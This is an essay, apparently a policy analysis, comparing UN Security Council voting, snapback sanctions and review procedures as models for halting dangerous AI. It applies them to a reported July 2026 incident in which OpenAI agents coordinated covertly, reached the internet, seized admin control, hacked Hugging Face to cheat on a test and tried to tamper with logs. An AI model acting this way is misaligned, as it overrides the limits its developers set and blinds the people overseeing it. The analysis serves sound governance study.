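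The veto is equivalent to a very unequal distribution of votes. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) shows that the Council would reach the same results if each permanent member had seven votes, each elected member had one, and a proposal needed 39. If one permanent member opposed a proposal, the other fourteen members would have only 38 votes between them.

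Other indices give less extreme results. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, reports that a permanent member has about 10 times the power of an elected member on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times on the Deegan-Packel index. The Banzhaf index ignores the order in which members join and counts the winning groups that would lose if a particular member left. There are 848 such groups for each permanent member and 84 for each elected one. The Deegan-Packel index counts only groups that need every member to win, and gives each member of a group equal credit. Each of these groups has five permanent and four elected members, so each permanent member is in all of them and each elected member is in 40%.

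Of the two better-known indices of voting power, the Banzhaf index suits members who decide independently, and the Shapley-Shubik index suits members whose views tend to move together, according to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023). Shared test results on an AI model would tend to move members' views together, although alliances could divide them again.

The Shapley-Shubik index leaves out alliances because it treats every order in which states could join a coalition as equally likely. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) found that excluding groups of states that would not work together can change shares of power considerably. The index also gives France and the United States the same power, although only the United States can stop a Californian company under its own law.

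A high score on the index also does not let a permanent member pass a proposal alone. In August 2020 the United States proposed extending expiring arms restrictions on Iran. The draft received 2 votes in favour and 2 against, with 11 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Announces Failure to Adopt Text on Iran Sanctions*, so it would have failed even without a veto. Seven elected members can likewise block a proposal by withholding their votes, because the remaining eight members cannot supply the nine votes needed.

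### Who can end a measure

A Security Council measure without an end date normally stays in force until the Council votes to end it, and any permanent member can veto that decision. The lawyer David Caron described this problem in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). He thought the Council could lawfully adopt an easier voting rule for ending a measure. The broad trade sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq in August 1990 had no end date and lasted until May 2003, partly because the United States and Britain opposed lifting them.

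The imaginary council shows how much it matters whether a halt is already in force. It would impose a halt only if p was above 40%. Ending one would need nine votes and the consent of all five permanent members, so p would have to fall below 14%, the lowest threshold among the five. If p was 25%, the council would neither impose a halt nor lift an existing one.

*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) argues that members may hesitate to let a resolution pass because it is so hard to undo. Making resolutions easier to end might persuade a doubtful permanent member to accept stronger measures. This would lower C in the formula, because the member would be less likely to be stuck with a mistake.

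### The reversed default for Iran

Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, handled this problem in an unusual way. Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for an end to UN sanctions. The United States and its European partners wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without Russian or Chinese votes if Iran broke the deal.

Under the resolution, any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief (UN News, 2025). Unless it adopted a resolution to continue the relief, the old sanctions returned automatically, a procedure that became known as "snapback". A permanent member that wanted sanctions could therefore restore them by vetoing the relief, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this.

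Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief received 4 votes in favour and 9 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the nuclear deal for six months failed a week later by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Neither draft received the nine votes it needed, so opponents did not need a veto to block it.

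Russia and China have never accepted the result. They argue that the Europeans had no right to trigger the procedure and that the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025. After the second vote, Russia's delegate said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Most other Council members consider the sanctions binding.

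The dispute has damaged enforcement. By June 2026 the committee that oversees the sanctions had no chair, and Russia and China had rejected the candidates for its panel of experts (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The dispute also delayed the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees by eight months, the longest such delay ever (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

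Britain says the sanctions still bind every state, but that losing the panel will make the Council's job harder (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*). The United States wants a monitoring panel outside the Council (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). The head of the IAEA told the Council that, at the end of October, Iran had still not let inspectors verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

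### A similar rule for AI

A reversed default could be useful for AI if governments agreed on it before a crisis. For example, the Council could allow a developer to sell a powerful model under agreed safeguards. If a state reported a serious breach, sales would stop unless the Council voted to let them continue. The host state could not veto the halt, though it would have had to accept the arrangement in advance.

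Snapback would be much harder to agree on for frontier systems than it was for Iran. The Security Council had already imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, so snapback only had to restore them. No similar restrictions exist for frontier systems, and the United States would have to accept a procedure that could be used against its own companies. It might accept one limited to stolen models or to developers in countries without a veto, but other governments would see the double standard.

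Thirty days would also be too long for a release as quick as Astra's, so a deadline for an AI halt would have to be a few days at most. But a faster procedure is easier to abuse. Britain argued in 2025 that resolution 2231 required only a notification from one state in the deal. If the same rule applied to AI, a government could take a foreign competitor off the market by alleging a breach.

The Council could reduce this risk by requiring notifications from several states in different regions, or a finding by independent testers. Resolution 2231 is a precedent for relying on experts, because it ended the earlier sanctions once the Council received an IAEA report that Iran had taken certain steps, as Galbraith describes. An AI resolution could similarly end a halt when testers confirmed that a company had fixed its model, so the company would not have to win over every permanent member.

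The rule would also need to state exactly who could trigger the halt. The United States tried to restore the sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Most Council members said it had lost the right to do so, and the Council took no action. Even a clear rule cannot guarantee cooperation. If China regarded a halt as unlawful, its data centres could go on running the model.

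### Time limits

An end date gives a restricted company some protection, because those who want to continue the measure have to make their case again. But in the Security Council, it also lets any permanent member end a measure that nearly everyone supports by vetoing its renewal. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of sanctions on people who threatened peace in Mali. According to the United Nations, the United Arab Emirates regretted that the sanctions and their panel of experts were ending despite wide support.

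In March 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, as UN News' *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel* describes. The sanctions had no end date, so they stayed in force, but the panel could no longer report on violations. Eleven countries set up their own monitoring team later that year.

For AI, it would be better to set short limits on restrictions and give inspectors a permanent mandate. An emergency halt might last 14 days, after which a treaty council could renew it for 90 days on stronger evidence. If no member had a veto, the council could renew such measures more reliably than the Security Council. It should still require new tests for each renewal, because governments can otherwise keep renewing a temporary measure indefinitely.

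### Kadi and the right to an answer

In October 2001 the Security Council's sanctions committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets, as the listing required. He received no evidence against him and no hearing, and he spent years trying to learn why he had been listed.

In September 2008 the Court of Justice of the EU annulled the EU's freeze as it applied to him. It held that the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to effective review by a court and to property. The judges said they were reviewing the EU's own law, not the Council's resolution. They left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistakes.

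The EU then gave Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen. The UN removed him from its list in October 2012. In July 2013 the Court ruled for him again, because the EU had produced no evidence to support the allegations.

A developer could use the Kadi judgments to challenge a UN Security Council order that the EU carried out against it. European judges could not cancel the order itself, but they could annul the EU measure that implemented it. A UN body that wanted its restrictions to last in the EU would therefore need reasons and evidence that would hold up in court. The US government published little evidence for its June 2026 directive against Anthropic, so that directive would be a poor model.

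### The UN Ombudsperson

Partly in response to such cases, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009 for people on its al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, talks to the person seeking removal and reports to the sanctions committee. The test is whether there is now enough information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. The same test would suit AI well, because a company could have a restriction lifted by showing that it had fixed the model, even if the original decision was correct.

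Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a person from the list has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the listing or one of them takes the question to the Council. No member overturned a recommendation in the office's first decade.

The permanent members have accepted this independent reviewer. All 15 Council members voted in December 2015 to extend the office's mandate, according to the United Nations (2015) catalogue entry. But the Ombudsperson covers only the al-Qaida and Islamic State list, where few governments have an interest in protecting those listed or in keeping an innocent person on the list. A reviewer who could free a Chinese company from an American-backed restriction would face much more pressure.

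The process also takes many months, which would be too slow for a frontier model. A reviewer of decisions about AI would need a deadline of perhaps 30 days and enough staff to repeat the main tests, and should have had no part in the original decision.

Some scholars want the Council itself to meet similar standards. In *Power, Procedures and Periphery*, Peters discusses Devika Hovell's argument that the Council acts on behalf of the international community and therefore owes it duties to inform, consult, give reasons and account for its actions. On this view, a permanent member that vetoes a measure out of self-interest violates its duty. In practice, states do not yet treat such a veto as unlawful.

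### Delay and secret evidence

Safeguards that come before a decision delay it, which can be costly if the danger is real. In that case, the host state's halt would prevent losses of about $20 million a day over 90 days. A needless halt would cost about $13 million a day. If the probability that the danger is real is 60%, holding ten days of hearings before the halt would cost an average of $120 million in preventable losses. Halting first and holding the hearings during the halt would cost an average of $53 million in needless restriction. At a probability of 20%, the figures are $40 million and $107 million, so the hearings should come first.

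Advance notice can also defeat the purpose of a measure. In the first Kadi judgment, the Court accepted that the EU need not warn people before first freezing their assets, because they could move the money. A developer that expected a halt could publish its model's weights or copy them to another country. A short emergency halt, with reasons within a day or two and a hearing within two weeks, would protect the public and still let the company respond soon afterwards.

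Some evidence has to stay secret. A full test report on the hospital-hacking model might explain how to break into a hospital, and information about a planned attack might expose an informant. But these risks are seldom a good reason to withhold test results from the developer, which already has the model and could use the results to repair it. The council could send the developer the full report and publish a summary that names the version tested, the risk category, the main results and the conditions for lifting the halt.

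Intelligence about thieves or terrorists is harder to disclose. In its second Kadi judgment, the EU Court of Justice allowed authorities to withhold sensitive evidence from the person concerned, but judges could take it into account only if they had seen it. The UN Ombudsperson has agreements with several governments for access to secret material, but cannot force any government to share it. In some cases, Britain and Canada let security-cleared lawyers examine such evidence and challenge it on behalf of the person affected.

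An AI council could use cleared reviewers in the same way. If a government refused to show them its evidence, the council should let its emergency halt expire, though the government could still restrict the model under its own law. This rule would sometimes allow a dangerous model to be released because a government was protecting a source, but without it, any government could keep a competitor's product off the market by claiming to have secret proof.

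## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident under each arrangement

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no treaty council could order an emergency halt and no cleared reviewers could demand the evidence. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published enough dates to work out when each kind of body could have intervened and with what powers.

### The break-in

The first signs came in May, when agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving one another unauthorised messages, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some also reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty connected it to a test of hacking skills but advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after an internal system had failed,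 staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many already had the right answer but wrongly predicted that the scoring software would reject it, so the attack did not improve their results. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it. Both ran with reduced safeguards because the test was supposed to measure their full abilities.

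Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before the public knew whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. Another alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It concluded on 20 July that they were probably responsible, told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July.

On 26 August OpenAI published its full account, and two groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. Three investigators had spent a total of six days working at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat and that 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according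 to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They therefore covered the attack but not the June decision to let the test continue.

### The responses

OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the prototype. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its other training for two weeks. No public authority appears to have ordered any of this.

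US Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions on 9 September, with answers due by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He accused the company of redacting many important details and of recklessly continuing its tests. METR had said that, apart from exceptions noted in its report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Both statements could be true, because METR studied one week of the agents' behaviour, while Hawley was also asking about the company's decisions.

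Another senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Seven weeks after the disclosure, he evidently thought the agencies did not have enough information.

On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents, particularly more capable ones. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it thought AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company policy. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*,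 the panel also found that several layers of protection, including monitoring and response, had failed at once. Its mandate did not allow it to prescribe a restriction.

Two days later the Security Council discussed the summer's incidents with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026), Britain wanted a single set of global safety standards, while the United States opposed new international controls. The meeting produced no order or formal finding.

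### The host state

According to Hashim's column *OpenAI's rogue agents are a wake-up call*, Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before OpenAI's role was known. OpenAI might also have had to report it to California under the state's existing rule that a "critical safety incident" be reported within 15 days. That report would have been due by 4 August if the period began on 20 July.

It is unclear whether the break-in met California's definition. Most of it concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited, and Hugging Face had found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models. But the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents got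 round OpenAI's controls, and some tried to tamper with logs, as Greenblatt reported. Lawyers could still dispute whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

American officials could have acted without a vote, but their existing powers were poorly suited to stopping the test. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic cut off foreign users. A similar order to OpenAI could have kept foreign staff away from the prototype, but Americans in San Francisco could have continued the test. Hugging Face could have asked a court to forbid further attacks, but OpenAI was already shutting the test down by the time Hugging Face learned who was responsible.

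Congress could fill this gap. After the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to build "kill switches" to shut their models down quickly, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. A kill switch would not have helped on 27 June unless someone had decided to use it. OpenAI asked for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

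### The European Commission

The Commission probably learned of the incident slightly before the public, as its officials later said that OpenAI had told them before announcing it. The announcement came about a day after the company's finding on 20 July. The EU's code of practice allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI seems to have been well within that limit.

The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, 12 days after the announcement. From then on, the Commission could have demanded records, tested Sol and required OpenAI to restrict it in Europe, under existing law and without a vote by member states. It could also have decided whether the break-in counted as a serious incident under EU rules.

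The Commission would have found the prototype harder to restrict because it had never been on the European market. Restricting Sol would have affected European customers who used a version with its normal safeguards, which OpenAI says would have identified the agents' conduct as unsafe. The Commission could more usefully have made better isolation of OpenAI's tests a condition of selling Sol in Europe. A court might have had to decide whether the AI Act allowed that condition.

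### The General Assembly

UN members learned of OpenAI's role from its public announcement on 21 July. The General Assembly could then have met and adopted a resolution declaring that people had lost control of an AI system. Under existing law, the resolution would have needed a simple majority, or two-thirds if members treated the matter as one of peace and security. It could also have recommended isolated test networks and independent checks, but each government would have decided whether to require them.

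Without an agreed scale, delegates might have spent much of the debate on what "loss of control" meant. They could have used one from a think tank, though adopting any such scale is only a proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sets out warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control, and treats the break-in as evidence of a dangerous pattern. Governments would still have needed to agree on the right level for an attack that involved hundreds of agents but did limited damage.

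### The Security Council

Nothing obliged OpenAI or the United States to inform the Council before the public announcement. Under existing law, nine members could then have found a threat to the peace if no permanent member objected. With that finding, the Council could have ordered the United States to suspend similar tests until another team had checked their isolation. The US government would have had to carry out the order under its own law, which might have required a new statute.

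The facts would have made a weak case for Council action, because the agents had attacked a private company, no government had sent them, and the attack was over before anyone knew who was responsible. The Australian incident in June gave the Council a somewhat better reason to act, because it involved a foreign government's website. But an Australian review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update. Unless further attacks seemed likely, many members would probably have preferred a discussion to a binding order.

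### A treaty agency

No treaty agency for frontier AI existed, so every step in this route is a proposal. Developers would have to report serious AI incidents within 24 hours, and the agency's experts would grade each one on a published scale. A council of 15 states could then order a 14-day halt by a two-thirds vote, with no veto. Its members would already have promised to pass the national laws needed to enforce the halt.

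If OpenAI had reported its finding on 20 July, the agency would have known by 21 July. The council could have voted a day or two later, but OpenAI had already stopped the test. The vote would still have mattered, because OpenAI could not then have restarted the test on its own judgement. Inspectors could also have looked beyond the week that OpenAI chose for METR and Redwood.

The table compares the routes. P marks a proposal, and the unmarked steps rest on existing law.

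| Route | Who would have known, and when | Who could classify the event | Vote needed | What could be ordered | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Police in mid-July; California by 4 August, if the law applied | State and federal officials, each under their own laws | None | Limits on foreign access, or a court order; P: mandatory tests and kill switches | OpenAI |
| European Commission | The Commission, on 20 or 21 July | The Commission | None | From 2 August, access to records and limits on Sol in the EU | OpenAI |
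| General Assembly | All members, on 21 July | The Assembly; P: using an agreed scale | Simple majority, or two-thirds on peace and security | Nothing binding | Each government, if it chose |
| Security Council | Its members, on 21 July or earlier if a government told them | The Council, as a threat to the peace | Nine of 15, with no veto | A suspension of similar tests | The United States, through its own law |
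| Treaty agency | P: the agency, by 21 July | P: the agency's experts | P: ten of 15, with no veto | P: a 14-day halt and inspections | P: the United States, under a law it had promised to pass |

### Where the routes differ most

Stopping the attack would have required power over a test inside an American company. The Commission could threaten OpenAI's European sales, and the General Assembly could put public pressure on the company. The Security Council or a treaty council could stop the test by an order to the United States, but only if the American government cooperated. American law therefore matters even under the international arrangements, and in July it gave regulators no obvious power to halt an internal test.

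OpenAI was testing the models to find out how dangerous they were, so a long ban on such tests would also leave regulators with less evidence for classifying them. It would be better to let the tests resume as soon as outsiders had checked that the agents could not reach the internet.

The routes also differ in when someone outside the company would have learned of the danger. No existing route would clearly have required a report before the agents reached Hugging Face. If the treaty had required companies to report any agent that gained unauthorised internet access, even if it had harmed nobody, OpenAI's duty staff could have reported the 27 June alarm by the next day, 13 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A 14-day halt from 29 June would have prevented OpenAI from resuming its cyber tests on 7 July.

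That outcome depends on inspectors recognising a danger that OpenAI's own staff missed. A broad duty would also produce many reports. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A council that stopped work after every case would do a lot of needless harm, so the agency should usually inspect first and ask for a halt only if the escape could happen again.

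### If the developer hides the event

OpenAI would have struggled to hide this attack. Hugging Face had already noticed the break-in, and an OpenAI server name had appeared in its investigation, according to OpenAI. A smaller victim might never have linked the attack to OpenAI. CNA relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had also used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission, so the full extent of their activity may still be unknown.

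If OpenAI had concealed the incident, the General Assembly and Security Council would have had to learn of it from a victim, a whistleblower or a government's intelligence service. American investigators could have obtained warrants or subpoenas, and California protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The Commission could have fined OpenAI for giving false or incomplete answers, but only if it had known enough to ask the relevant questions.

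A treaty agency would have the same problem unless its members gave it the right to demand inspections and a safe way for employees to contact it. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. That would make a selective account easier to expose, but an investigation cannot begin until someone knows an incident has happened.

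### If the host state objects

An objection from the US government would largely rule out federal action, though California could still enforce its own reporting law and Hugging Face could still go to court. The United States could veto a Security Council order but not a discussion there. The General Assembly could pass a recommendation over American opposition, but it could not make OpenAI comply.

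The Commission would have the strongest response of any existing body, because the United States could not veto a restriction on Sol in Europe, but it could put pressure on the EU through trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Under similar pressure, EU governments might urge the Commission to accept a promise from OpenAI instead of restricting the model.

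If the United States were a member, the treaty council could outvote it, but inspectors would still need American help to enter OpenAI's offices. If the US government refused, other members could restrict the company's products in their own countries. If the United States had never joined, members could do little more than impose those restrictions, and the prototype could continue running in California.
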